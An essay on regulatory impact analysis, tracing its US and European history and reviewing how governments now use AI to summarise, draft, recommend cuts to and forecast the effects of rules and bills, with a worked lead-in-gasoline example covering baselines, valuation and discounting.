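# What decades of regulatory impact assessment predict about AI-driven policy analysis

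## What impact analysis requirements are and why governments adopted them

An impact analysis is a written forecast and comparison of the effects of a proposed regulation or bill. Officials must prepare it before their government adopts the proposal. Americans call the document a regulatory impact analysis; the European Union and the United Kingdom call it an impact assessment. The United States began to require such documents in the 1970s, and almost every member of the EU and of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, has since done the same. A legislature that uses an AI system to forecast and weigh the effects of its bills is asking for the same kind of document. An AI analysis is an impact analysis, or a main part of one, that an AI system produces. Fifty years of human-written analyses are the longest record of what happens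 when a government demands such forecasts, though we cannot be sure from them how well AI analyses will work.

Radaelli and De Francesco (2010), in *Regulatory Impact Assessment*, reserve the term for an appraisal that is both systematic and mandatory, which excludes a forecast that a ministry commissions by choice. Harrington and Morgenstern (2004), in *Evaluating Regulatory Impact Analyses*, define it more narrowly by method, as economic analysis of a regulation. This is usually benefit-cost analysis, which expresses a proposal's good and bad effects in the same year's money and subtracts total costs from total benefits to find its net benefits. Under American guidelines at the time, analysts were asked to state the need for the regulation, discuss alternatives, assess the benefits and costs of each, and explain the choice.

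In the United States, the agency that proposes a rule also writes the impact analysis, sometimes through consultants. Suppose the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) plans to limit emissions from a type of factory. It sends the draft rule to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the president's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OIRA is a review body, an office that checks analyses written by others. It decides whether the rule is "significant". According to the Center for Effective Government, the agency must supply the text of a significant rule, a statement of need and an assessment of costs and benefits. If the rule's annual economic effect is $100 million or more, the agency must also quantify the effects as far as it can and compare the rule with reasonable alternatives. OIRA then has 90 days to review the rule, with one possible 30-day extension, and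 the agency cannot publish it until the review ends. The public comments on the proposal, usually for at least 60 days, and the final version goes back to OIRA.

### How the requirement grew

The model for impact analysis requirements came from environmental law. The National Environmental Policy Act, which President Nixon signed on January 1, 1970, was the first federal statute to use an impact statement, according to *National Environmental Policy Act*, a guide from ACUS, the federal body that studies administrative procedure. The act required agencies to attach a detailed statement of environmental effects to their major actions. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* adds that this requirement also covered agencies' reports on proposals for legislation. In a 1977 *Memorandum Opinion*, a federal judge, Pratt, called the case before him the latest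 of several against agencies that had sent Congress legislative proposals without adequate statements.

The economic version began as a response to inflation. In November 1974, *Executive Order 11821* (Ford, 1974) required executive agencies to certify that they had evaluated the inflationary impact of each major regulation and legislative proposal. According to the Center for Progressive Reform, a group critical of the whole requirement, OMB officials soon concluded that the best way to judge a rule's inflationary effect was to compare its costs and benefits with those of the alternatives. At the end of 1976, *Executive Order 11949* (Ford, 1976) renamed the documents "Economic Impact Statements", a title that Miller, in *Lessons of the Economic Impact Statement Program*, thought more accurate.

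Agencies were slow to comply. Four months after Ford's order, the White House aide Connor (1975) warned Ford in *Inflation Impact Statements* that the order did not appear to be working. OMB was still waiting for five departments, including Defense and Justice, to say which of their activities counted as major. Three independent commissions had concluded that the order did not apply to them.

Ronald Reagan's Executive Order 12291, issued on February 17, 1981, gave the requirement its lasting form. Before proposing a major rule, an agency had to assess the benefits and costs of the rule and its alternatives, and OIRA reviewed the assessment. The Environmental Law Reporter (1981) observed that the order defined "major" more broadly than any earlier order had. The order also barred any regulatory action whose costs exceeded its benefits. Harrington and Morgenstern call these changes revolutionary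 because earlier assessments dealt with inflation, employment and company profits and did not weigh benefits against costs. This seems to conflict with the account of OMB's criteria under Ford. Most likely, OMB had asked for the comparison since the mid-1970s, but agencies seldom made it until Reagan's order assigned a White House office to check.

Bill Clinton replaced Reagan's order with Executive Order 12866 on September 30, 1993, and kept most of its procedures. Reagan had required benefits to "outweigh" costs, but Clinton required them to "justify" costs, which made room for effects that nobody could express in dollars. The current text, in the White House's *Executive Order 12866* (2025), still directs agencies to maximize net benefits, including distributive impacts and equity. The Economic Policy Institute's *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review* reports that Joe Biden amended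 the order in 2023 and Donald Trump revoked the amendment. Trump kept Clinton's order, and in February 2025 he extended its review to previously exempt independent regulatory agencies, but not to monetary policy. OIRA was still reviewing rules under the order in July 2026, when its *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) listed those awaiting a decision.

An act of Congress requires environmental impact statements, so opponents of a project can challenge a bad one in court. The requirement for benefit-cost analysis comes mainly from presidential orders, which a later president can rewrite and which statutes override where the two conflict. Congress has passed a few general laws that call for analysis, but Dudley and Ellig (2024), in *Regulatory Reform*, describe their coverage as limited. Most statutes that let agencies regulate don't specify whether benefits and costs should determine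 the decision.

The European Commission launched its own system in 2002. Until then, separate departments had assessed effects on areas such as small business, employment and the environment, and their findings overlapped or contradicted each other. The integrated assessment that replaced them took effect in January 2003, according to the OECD (2004). The Commission later added a review body, the Impact Assessment Board, since replaced by the Regulatory Scrutiny Board. Impact assessment also spread quickly elsewhere, partly through the OECD's recommendations. De Francesco's thesis, *A Comprehensive Analysis of Policy Diffusion*, follows 38 countries from 1968 to 2006 and finds that nearly all EU and OECD members had adopted some form of it. But formal adoption can have very little practical effect, as Ford had already discovered.

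### Informing, controlling and justifying

Economists, presidents and judges have wanted different things from these documents, and writers on the subject often slide from one to another without notice.

The stated purpose of impact analysis is to help officials make better decisions by giving them an analyst's account of the options and their likely effects. This works only if the forecasts are reasonably accurate and arrive before the decision, and if the official is legally free to act on them.

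Governments also require impact analysis to control their agencies, a motive Radaelli and De Francesco explain with principal-agent theory. Congress and the president delegate power to an agency that knows far more about its field than they do, and the agency may use that advantage to pursue its own aims. A compulsory analysis makes the agency disclose what it plans and who will pay. The review also takes time, so politicians can step in before the rule is finished. They can also use the requirement to push a slow agency into regulating. Presidents have been fairly open about wanting control. OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) describes Trump's extension of review as a way to ensure "Presidential supervision of the Executive Branch". A 1981 White House statement in the Reagan Library, covering the first hundred days of Reagan's order, reported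 that the number of proposed rules had fallen by roughly half, partly because of a separate postponement. Such a drop suggests that the White House had gained some control over the agencies, whether or not the remaining rules were any better.

The third purpose is to justify a decision to courts and the public. When an agency publishes its reasoning, judges can review it and citizens can dispute it. In *Reconsidering NEPA*, Daniels, Follett and Salzman say the impact statement is why the Act is by far the most litigated environmental statute. Dudley and Ellig note that federal courts increasingly read vague statutory language as requiring some economic analysis. Someone writing for a hostile judge has good reason to be both thorough and defensive. Radaelli and De Francesco take a less flattering explanation from organization theory, which is that public bodies may produce forecasts because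 forecasts make them look legitimate, whether or not anyone uses them.

Under the Clean Air Act, an analysis can serve one of these purposes but not another. The act forbids the EPA to consider cost when it sets national limits on pollutants in outdoor air. Harrington and Morgenstern point out that the EPA prepares benefit-cost analyses of those limits anyway, and did so for ozone and fine particles. The EPA can't lawfully use the cost side of such an analysis to set the limit, but the White House and the public can still learn from it what the limit will cost. Someone who judged the analysis only as advice to the decision-maker would miss that use.

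The balance also differs between countries. European ministers supervise delegated rulemaking more directly than American presidents do, so they have less need for a special procedure to control it, and theories of presidential control apply only loosely to Europe.

### Regulations and bills

A regulation, or rule, is a general instruction with the force of law that an agency issues under powers a legislature has given it. A bill is a proposal for the legislature to enact, and it may create those powers. The American requirement applies to executive agencies when they issue rules, but not to Congress.

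This leaves a gap where many of the large choices are made. Harrington and Morgenstern give the example of fuel economy. In 1975 Congress wrote the standard for cars into the statute and left the standard for light trucks to an agency. Each carmaker could average across its cars and across its trucks, but not across the two together or with other carmakers, although freer trading might have saved the same fuel at lower cost. Congress had settled much of the design before an agency analyst began to study a truck rule.

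Congress gets a budget score for its own bills, an official estimate of how a bill would change government revenue and spending. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) produces the score. For most bills that affect spending or revenue, a Senate committee's report must include CBO's figures for the first fiscal year and the next four, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Reports* (2008). A budget score is narrower than an impact analysis. A bill that made every factory install a costly filter might barely change the federal budget, even if the cost to the factories and the value of the cleaner air ran into billions of dollars.

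Congress does require some parts of a wider analysis. CBO must also estimate the direct costs of mandates on state and local governments and on business when those costs exceed a threshold. Senate rules call for an evaluation of each bill's regulatory impact, including its economic effects, its paperwork and its effect on privacy. GAO's *A Technical Guide To Assessing and Preparing Economic Impact Analysis* gave congressional staff instructions for the economic part. But a committee may omit the evaluation if it explains why compliance is "impracticable". Harrington and Morgenstern found nothing in the legislative process to match a good agency analysis. They add that major bills attract plenty of studies, but most come from supporters and opponents.

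In October 1974 the House of Representatives amended its rules to require committees to prepare an inflation impact statement for every bill they reported. Connor's papers show that by the following March several members were complaining on the record that compliance was inadequate, and committee staff were asking OMB, an arm of the presidency, for help. In 2021 a group of Republicans proposed requiring inflation statements in committee reports, but LegiScan's *US HR468* (2021) records that the resolution died in committee. The 1974 rule is about as close as an American legislature has come to ordering forecasts of its own bills, though the evidence on it covers only five months in one chamber.

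Other countries start earlier in the process. The European Commission assesses its legislative proposals before sending them to the European Parliament and the Council, and British departments publish assessments of many government bills. Wiener (2013), in *The Diffusion of Regulatory Oversight*, describes a French law under which the government must prepare an impact analysis, and the Conseil d'Etat must review it, before a bill goes to the National Assembly. Vietnam has a similar rule. But in all these cases an executive body analyzes its own draft, and the legislature may then amend the bill so much that the analysis no longer describes it.

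Whether a lesson from agencies applies to legislatures therefore depends on which part of the agency setting produced it. Forecasting a factory's compliance costs is much the same task whether the duty comes from a rule or a statute, so findings about accuracy should transfer fairly well when a bill is as specific as a rule. Many bills are less specific because they leave the details to regulations that nobody has written yet. Findings about control transfer least well. OIRA can send a rule back because it has the president's backing, whereas a legislature has no superior to return its bills and can vote to waive its own rules. Courts also usually expect an agency to give reasons for a rule, but for a statute they mostly expect only a majority vote.

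### Three ways to judge an analysis

Harrington and Morgenstern distinguish three tests.

A content test checks whether an analysis contains the elements its guidelines require, using only what its authors could have known when they wrote it. Some researchers apply a checklist to dozens of analyses, recording whether each one gives net benefits and discusses alternatives. Others read a single analysis closely for double counting, unreasonable assumptions or a badly chosen baseline (the forecast of what would happen without the proposal).

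An outcome test compares the analysis's forecasts with what later happened. This is hard because nobody can observe what would have happened without the rule. If emissions fall after a new rule, the researcher has to estimate how much they would have fallen anyway. Costs are also hard to measure, because firms often keep the figures private and one new machine may serve several purposes.

A function test checks whether the analysis improved the decision it was written for. There is no decision process without the analysis to compare against, and one is hard even to imagine because officials would probably have done some analysis without a requirement. Harrington and Morgenstern found a fair amount of research on analyses as stand-alone documents, but much less on how they contributed to better regulation.

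They reasonably treat the tests as complements, since a complete and well-argued document can rest on a forecast that turns out wrong, and an accurate forecast can reach an official who decided months before. The function test comes closest to the official purpose of informing a decision. None of the three directly measures whether a president gained control of an agency or whether a court found the reasons sufficient, so an analysis that fails them may still have done what the politicians who required it wanted.

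## How governments and legislatures now use AI to analyse proposals

By late 2026 most parliaments used AI, but very little of that use was analysis of what a bill would do. The best adoption figure comes from the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the world organization of national parliaments. In preliminary survey data from its *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026), 88 percent of parliaments report using AI, a figure that combines all uses.

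The same document summarizes a three-day meeting in Rome in May 2026, where officials from 23 parliaments compared their experience with AI. They discussed staff training, data management, dependence on suppliers, and trials of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step. Two weeks before the meeting, one supplier had switched off a parliament's model. The summary mentions no parliament that uses AI to forecast or evaluate the effects of bills.

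The tasks IPU material does describe are more modest. The IPU's *Innovation Tracker issue 26* covers translation and live transcription. *AI in Parliament resources*, a web page that collects guidance, lists bill drafting and amendments first among its use cases. Albin (2026) reports that Germany's Bundestag identified around 180 uses between mid-2023 and the end of 2024, in an exercise that explored possibilities rather than counting working systems.

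Official figures probably miss a good deal of AI use in parliaments, since the IPU found that much of it is informal and undeclared. Staff and members use personal accounts, and some members buy tools with their allowances. Someone may well be asking a chatbot what a bill would cost without the parliament knowing. *From Shadow to Institutional AI* (Rey, 2026) notes that Chile's Chamber of Deputies now requires a declaration of AI involvement on every institutional document.

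Governments and legislatures use AI, or plan to use it, to find and summarize text, draft new text, recommend changes to rules and estimate what a proposal would do. Only the last of these provides the forecast that an impact analysis needs. Estimates are also the hardest output to check because they concern events that haven't happened yet, while a reader can check a summary against the bill right away.

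### Searching and summarizing

Some of these systems are already running. Rey reports that the National Assembly of Mauritius set rules for AI before building a generative AI portal that runs on its own parliamentary data. Deloitte's *Future of regulation* reports that New South Wales has brought its laws into one machine-readable system, the Legislation Twin. No evaluation of either system seems to be public.

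The Congressional Research Service (CRS), which does research for members of the US Congress, seems to be the only legislative body that has reported test results. It has a backlog of bill summaries, mostly for bills that never reach the floor, and hoped AI would help clear it. On June 25, 2026, its director, Karen Donfried, told a House committee that CRS had tried six models on about 1,000 bills over two years. Less than 3 percent of the results met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI, but less than 3% of results met their standards* (2026).

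CRS staff write these summaries for a living, so their judgment deserves some weight. The result is still a poor guide to what the best models could do by the end of 2026, because the figure pools six models over two years in which models improved quickly, and may hide large differences between the first and the last. A summary can also fail a strict standard over a fault that an editor would fix in a minute. Donfried gave the figure while asking for $1.6 million a year for more specialized models and five technical staff, so she evidently expects better tools to improve the results. CRS plans to test five more products in fiscal 2027, including ChatGPT and Claude.

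CRS did not ask for forecasts, but the test is relevant to forecasting because a model that misstates a bill's contents is unlikely to predict the bill's effects correctly.

Congressional offices are already using AI without waiting for the tests. One of Representative Anna Paulina Luna's amendment summaries reached the House Rules Committee with the words "Claude responded" still in it. Afterwards, on the day before the hearing, Luna said that "most staff" use AI.

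### Drafting

In December 2025 the US Department of Transportation showed more than 100 of its staff how to write regulations with its version of Google's Gemini. In January 2026 ProPublica reported the plan to use Gemini this way, drawing on agency records and interviews with six staff members. One attendee recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work of writing a regulation. The presenter typed in a topic from the audience, and Gemini produced something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document an agency publishes to invite public comment on a planned rule. One staff member noticed that it seemed to lack the text of the rule.

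The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted rules to go from an idea to a draft ready for OIRA in 30 days. He told colleagues that getting a draft from Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes and that the rules did not have to be very good: "We want good enough." As of January 2026, the only known use was a Federal Aviation Administration rule that the department had drafted with AI but not published. The department does not appear to have published any evaluation of the drafts.

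ProPublica's account describes the writing of rules and does not mention cost-benefit analysis, but a significant rule needs an assessment of costs and benefits by the time OIRA reviews it. If the department kept to 30 days, its economists would have at most a month for work that depends on knowing what the rule says. They would have to analyse it less thoroughly, use AI themselves or start before the draft existed. A fast drafting tool could therefore create demand for AI analysis even where nobody had planned to use it.

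### Recommending which rules to cut or change

The best-documented system for recommending regulatory changes came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting office. TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law, still tasked with deleting half of US regulations*, citing the Washington Post, reported in July 2025 that DOGE planned to run about 200,000 federal regulations through an AI tool and expected to mark about 100,000 for deletion. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) had already used the tool to make decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections in under two weeks.

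The instructions that HUD staff received later became public through a freedom of information request. According to HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), the tool gives each section of a regulation its own row in a spreadsheet and reports whether a statute requires that section. It then recommends full or partial deletion where it finds grounds. Staff can agree, disagree or exclude the section. Lawyers check the spreadsheet and upload it, and the software drafts the documents that would repeal the rule. Once the public has commented, further software groups the comments by similar arguments. Staff pick the arguments they consider relevant, and the software drafts the final rule.

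The instructions make elimination "the default case". A reviewer who wants to keep a section that the tool would delete should write three or four sentences explaining why, but needs only about one to delete a section that the tool would keep. Agency staff formally make all the decisions, as the presentation stresses, but overruling the tool takes them more work when they want to keep a section than when they want to delete one.

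The tool applies nine criteria. Most are legal, such as whether a regulation goes beyond its statute. Three are economic: whether costs to private parties appear to outweigh public benefits, whether the rule impedes things like innovation, and whether it unduly burdens small businesses. The instructions describe all three as matters of "high-level" policy and do not require a calculation. Economic analysis appears only in the drafting software, which was to include "basic economic impact" at first and a more complex version in "a month or so". So the tool seems to have recommended deletions before anyone had estimated their effects, although impact analysis requirements are meant to ensure that the estimates come first.

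In its sales pitch, DOGE estimated the time saved at 93 percent but showed no measurements to support this. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop, in *DOGE pitched AI-fueled 'regulation extermination' tool to HUD*, that DOGE's assumptions about reviewing public comments were "wildly incorrect", because even a hurried review often took weeks. If reviews take longer than DOGE assumed, the tool could save more time, but the objection also suggests that its designers did not know the work well. In May 2026, FedScoop could not establish whether HUD had written or rescinded any rule on the tool's advice, and HUD's inventory of its AI uses does not list the tool. Nobody seems to have published an evaluation of the tool's recommendations.

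In the summer of 2025 Governor Glenn Youngkin of Virginia authorized a more modest system, a pilot in which AI agents read the state's regulations, flag contradictions and redundancies, and suggest changes of wording. The Washington Examiner's *AI is being implemented in government. How does that work legislatively?* calls it the first such use by an American state and adds that agencies must approve whatever the system proposes. Deloitte says the pilot also scans statutes and guidance. Neither account says that it forecasts the effects of dropping a rule, which is a different task from finding contradictions. Virginia does not appear to have published an evaluation of how often the flags were right.

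An Alabama bill, HB524, would go further and require cost-benefit analysis by AI. Introduced on February 26, 2026, it would make state agencies review all their rules with AI by April 1, 2027, and every quarter after that. According to the AI-written summary in BillTrack50's *AL HB524* (2026), the analysis would have to cover training, fees, paperwork and the number of people affected, and identify possible savings. Staff with relevant expertise would have to approve every analysis. An agency that kept a rule the AI had flagged as unnecessarily burdensome would have to document the rule's public benefits and explain why a less burdensome alternative would not work. The summary mentions no matching duty for an agency that repeals a rule.

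HB524's last recorded action is its referral to a House committee on the day it was introduced, so it is only a proposal. Unlike the federal tool, the bill would require each agency to publish a yearly report giving the number of rules it reviewed, modified or eliminated and summarizing which AI recommendations it accepted or rejected. Researchers could use these reports to begin a function test. Agencies would also have to estimate savings to regulated parties, but apparently not the public benefits lost when a rule is eliminated.

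### Estimating effects

The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plan for forecasting the effects of laws. On April 14, 2025, the government announced that it would use AI to write and revise laws and created a Regulatory Intelligence Office under the cabinet's general secretariat to run the project. Akin's *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws* (2025) describes a planned database that would combine laws with court judgments and government services to track how laws affect society. Gulf News' *UAE to integrate AI into its legal system* adds that the system would monitor those effects in real time and continuously propose amendments.

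A month later the general secretariat presented the plan to more than 120 officials. The UAE Cabinet's *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (2025) says the system will simulate the impact of regulations before the government issues them and measure it afterwards. That would cover both the forecast in an impact analysis and the later comparison with actual outcomes needed to test it.

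In January 2026 the UAE government released a white paper at Davos, written with the technology company Presight and the consultancy PwC. Its central idea is a "digital twin", a live copy of the whole regulatory system. According to the UAE Cabinet's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026), the twin would propose amendments and simulate their impact on the economy and society, so the same system would suggest a change and supply the evidence for it. Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and 'dynamic' regulatory regime* adds that officials would monitor each new law against defined metrics and could issue guidance or adjust the law in response.

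On the public evidence, this system is still only a plan. In May 2025 the UAE cabinet still said that it "will be designed and built", and in 2026 Pinsent Masons described it as a vision that might or might not be realised. None of these accounts names a law whose effects the system has forecast, and no evaluation of any forecast appears to be public. In December 2026 the government also issued a decree-law on AI more generally, which requires people to review AI-generated decisions and recommendations in federal bodies, according to The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (2026).

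The projection that AI will make lawmaking up to 70 percent faster needs the same caution. The Tribune's *UAE Cabinet approves launch of first integrated regulatory intelligence ecosystem*, which carries the official news agency's text, applies the figure to research, drafting, evaluation and enactment together. Officials announced it before they had built the system, so they can't have measured it there. The figure is also ambiguous: if a law now takes ten months, cutting the time by 70 percent leaves three months, while working at 1.7 times the old speed leaves almost six. The general secretariat's later phrase, "from months to weeks", suggests that officials mean the bigger cut. Under either reading, the figure doesn't measure how good the system's forecasts would be.

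On October 21, 2026, Irina Okladnikova, then a candidate for deputy prime minister, told Russia's State Duma, the lower house of parliament, that the government had recently adopted a plan to digitize its regulatory system. Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Окладникова рассказала о перспективах применения ИИ для оценки воздействия законов* (2026) quotes her saying that the plan provides for the "further" introduction of AI into the preliminary assessment of the regulatory impact of all acts. "Further" implies that AI is already in some use, but the article describes no such use and gives no results. Okladnikova also said that about 20 percent of draft acts that go through public discussion are sent back for more work, and that drafters then improve or drop them. If the government kept publishing that rate, outsiders could see whether it changed after AI was introduced, though a change in either direction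 would be hard to interpret.

Legislative budget offices are a natural place to look for AI estimates of bills, since they already produce estimates under deadline. In its funding request for 2027, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) includes "artificial intelligence platforms" among its planned purchases from an $11.4 million budget for non-staff costs, which also covers cybersecurity and commercial data. The request does not link those platforms to estimating bills. *Transparency at CBO* (2026), the office's yearly account of its methods, lists more than a dozen explanatory reports and papers due in 2026, on subjects from Medicaid to veterans' benefits, but none about estimating with AI.

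No parliament or budget office is publicly known to have an AI system that estimates the effects of bills as part of its official work, though CBO may use AI to write code or search the literature for its estimates without saying so. If CBO did adopt such a system, outsiders could judge it more easily than the UAE's, because CBO already publishes reports on the accuracy of its past projections.

AI-made impact assessments may enter the legislative process informally, and could influence bills long before any legislature requires them. The Washington Examiner describes three ways they could be introduced: lawmakers could pass a bill, change their chamber's rules or let legislative offices start using them on their own. Colin Raby, one of the first AI specialists in Congress, told the paper that most adoption happens in the last way, as "a workflow upgrade, not a statutory mandate".

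## Producing an impact analysis step by step

Agencies build an impact analysis in a fairly fixed order. OMB's primer, *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, begins with the need for the rule and the baseline, then covers the alternatives and their consequences, and finally assigns those consequences monetary values. Every step combines facts with at least one judgement that data can't settle. AI systems can take over much of the factual work. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026), a set of guidelines for policymaking, lists collecting, interpreting and synthesising material and drafting among these tasks, and rates drafting as perhaps what the models currently do best. Whoever is responsible for the result still makes the judgements, unless they are built into the software without anyone noticing.

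*Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985), an analysis done for EPA, is a good example to follow through the steps because it lays out its assumptions. Refiners had added lead to gasoline since the 1920s as a cheap way to raise octane. EPA wanted to cut the limit from 1.1 grams per gallon of leaded gasoline to 0.1, and the analysis estimated what the cut would do.

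### From the problem to the forecast

Economists usually state the problem as a market failure. Schwartz and colleagues called leaded gasoline a classic negative externality because the drivers who bought it got cheaper fuel while other people bore most of the harm. Data could show the size of that harm, since gasoline had supplied about half the lead in Americans' blood during the 1970s. But whether the government should address a harm is a judgment that data can't settle. Few people doubted that it should act on lead, but many would doubt that it should restrict gambling. An AI system can collect evidence of harm quickly, and its users can check what it collects. The GW Regulatory Studies Center (2026), at George Washington University, recommends that language models extract specific measures from rulemaking documents and that researchers then validate them by traditional methods.

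The next step is to set the baseline. In 1982 EPA projected that lead use would fall steadily as older cars left the road. It fell more slowly than projected, largely because about 15.5 percent of the vehicles that needed unleaded gasoline were running on leaded. This "misfueling" also ruined the vehicles' pollution controls. Schwartz and colleagues corrected the baseline with new survey data.

Other baseline questions have no factual answer. If Congress orders an agency to write a rule, the agency can measure the rule's effects against the world before the statute, which includes the effects of everything Congress required, or against the world after it, which includes only the effects of what the agency itself chose. The GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023) reports that OMB's 2003 guidance, Circular A-4, recommended the pre-statute baseline for rules that largely restate a statute, and that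 the 2023 revision was more favorable to the post-statute baseline. Legislatures face a similar choice when a bill extends an expiring tax cut. The extension looks expensive if the baseline assumes the cut will lapse and free if it assumes the cut will continue.

AI should help most with baselines that are merely out of date. In its 2008 analysis of a limit on airborne lead, EPA used blood lead levels from 2002 to estimate benefits in 2016, and acknowledged that this might make the estimate too high or too low. Updating such figures is tedious, but software can do it whenever new data appear.

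Analysts then choose the alternatives to compare. Schwartz and colleagues considered public education and stricter enforcement against misfueling. Extending annual vehicle inspections to the whole country would have cost about $650 million a year, which was more than the cost of cutting the lead. It also would have done nothing about drivers who used leaded gasoline legally. For 1986, they also compared five lead limits. With some disputed health benefits left out, net benefits rose steadily from $455 million at 0.5 grams to $1,316 million at 0.1, the strictest of the five.

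When the best option is the strictest one analyzed, a still stricter one might be better. EPA examined a complete ban in a separate document because it worried that some older engines needed a little lead to protect their valves. An AI system could draft hundreds of variants and estimate their costs, while a human team manages five. Somebody still has to decide which kinds of option to consider, because an option that nobody studies can't come out best in the analysis.

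To forecast costs, the team ran a computer model of the refining industry once with the old lead limit and once with the new one, and took the difference as the cost of the rule. If the model overstated refineries' efficiency, the error affected both runs and mostly canceled out. Forecasting benefits required more steps. The team estimated how gasoline lead affected blood lead, and then how many fewer children would exceed 25 micrograms per deciliter, the level at which federal health officials advised further testing. The estimate for 1986 was 172,000 fewer children.

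The team could not tell how many misfuelers would stop, because that depended on how gas stations set prices and how drivers responded. They tried five assumptions and adopted an 80 percent drop in misfueling as their standard case. Later data could have settled that question, but not how strong the evidence for an effect must be before it counts toward a decision. EPA faced this second question when two new studies linked lead to high blood pressure in men. It chose to calculate the benefits of reducing blood pressure but not to rely on them.

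AI systems can read the studies behind a forecast and write the code for a model like the refinery one. Asking them directly for the answer is riskier. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?*, from the free-market think tank AEI, asked three chatbots how many hours a company would need in the first year to comply with a proposed federal reporting rule. The official estimate was 333 hours. ChatGPT's was 280, Grok's 380 and Claude's 1,140. AEI concluded from this and a second test that officials systematically underestimate such costs, but ChatGPT's first-year figure was below the official one, and the highest answer was about four times the lowest. Nobody had yet complied with the rule, so AEI could not check the estimates against actual hours.

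Researchers can use AI predictions in a randomized trial without having to trust them. Chance differences between the groups in a trial make the estimated effect less precise. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) describes adjusting for those differences with a language model's prediction of each participant's outcome. Good predictions make the estimate more precise, and the method keeps it unbiased even if the predictions are poor. A legislature could use this method when it pilots a program before passing it into law, though most bills never get a trial.

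### Putting effects into money

Some effects have a market price, so EPA's economists could value less frequent oil changes by looking up what an oil change cost. A child's lead poisoning has no market price, so they used the spending it would cause, which averaged about $900 in medical care and $2,600 in extra schooling for each child above the threshold. This left out pain and any lasting damage that treatment and schooling did not repair. Bernard Goldstein, who ran EPA's research office, said in EPA Journal's *Phasing Down Lead in Gasoline* (1985) that the agency had also put no dollar value on the effects of low-level lead on the brain, which it considered likely but unproven.

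Leaving an effect out of the dollar total values it at zero. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* describes a 2026 case in which EPA proposed to count only industry's costs, and not human health benefits, in its analysis of standards for combustion turbines.

Economists value avoided deaths using the value of a statistical life, which is the total people would pay for small reductions in risk that add up to one death avoided. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $10 to lower their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $1 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Schwartz and colleagues used $1 million, but EPA's guidelines allowed anything from $400,000 to $7 million. The blood pressure studies implied about 5,100 fewer deaths in 1986, which would be worth about $2 billion at the bottom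 of that range and $36 billion at the top.

Researchers can estimate what people pay for safety, for example from the higher wages in dangerous jobs. Whether that sum should guide how much a government spends is an ethical and politically contested question. An AI system can survey the published estimates and apply one consistently, but it will have to choose which one if nobody tells it.

### Discounting the future

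A dollar today is worth more than a dollar in thirty years, partly because someone could invest it in the meantime. Analysts therefore convert future amounts into present value:

PV = B/(1+r)^t

Here PV is the present value, B is a benefit or cost that arrives after t years, and r is the discount rate as a decimal, so 7 percent is 0.07. OIRA's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192* gives an example at 7 percent, in which $200 million is worth $187 million if it is one year away, $175 million if it is two years away and $163 million if it is three years away.

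When a policy's effects are spread over decades, the discount rate can determine whether its benefits exceed its costs. For example, it could determine whether a hypothetical bill should spend $300 million now on a flood barrier that would prevent $1 billion of damage in 30 years.

| Discount rate | Present value of the $1 billion | Net benefits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | $552 million | +$252 million |
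| 3 percent | $412 million | +$112 million |
| 7 percent | $131 million | −$169 million |

The barrier and the flood are the same in every row. The bill breaks even at a discount rate of about 4.1 percent. At 7 percent, the barrier would have to prevent nearly $2.3 billion of damage to be worth building, so a modest improvement in the flood forecast would not change the conclusion.

American agencies have used all three rates. OMB tells them in *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a list of answers to frequently asked questions, to report results at both 3 and 7 percent. According to Xie's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the 2023 revision set a default of 2 percent, up from 1.7 percent in the draft. In 2025 President Trump revoked the revision and restored the 2003 circular. The experts who reviewed the draft had also disagreed. The Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis collects their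 comments in *Ignored Peer Consensus on A-4* (2024). Joseph Aldy thought a lower main rate reasonable, while Glenn Blomquist wanted at least one alternative rate. Cary Coglianese warned that a single rate would give "a false sense of precision and certainty".

The return investors get in markets doesn't show how much the people who pay for a flood barrier owe to the people who will live behind it. AI adds little to the arithmetic, since any spreadsheet can do it, but it can hide the choice of discount rate. EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* describes how EPA, in line with Trump's order, changed the discount rate it tells its staff to use with one of its software tools. An AI system asked only for the net benefits of a flood barrier must also use some rate, and a reader who can't see that rate can't tell which row of the table the answer came from.

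### Adding up, doubt and distribution

OMB tells agencies to emphasize net benefits rather than the ratio of benefits to costs, and the lead analysis shows why. Excluding the blood pressure effects, the benefits for 1986 were $1,924 million and the costs $608 million, a ratio of about 3 to 1. But $914 million of those benefits were savings on vehicle maintenance, which an analyst could just as well subtract from the costs. The costs would then be negative and the ratio meaningless, but net benefits would still be $1,316 million.

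An AI system should be good at catching mistakes at this stage, such as counting transfers as costs, which Harrington and Morgenstern list. A tax payment, for example, is a loss to the taxpayer and an equal gain to the treasury. It is harder to decide how to treat effects that have no dollar value. *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) points out that benefit-cost analysis assumes every effect can be given one. In *Has Economic Analysis Improved Regulatory Decisions?*, Hahn and Tetlock (2008) favor the method but would let such effects change the decision in particular cases. They offer no rule for when, and it's hard to see what the rule would be.

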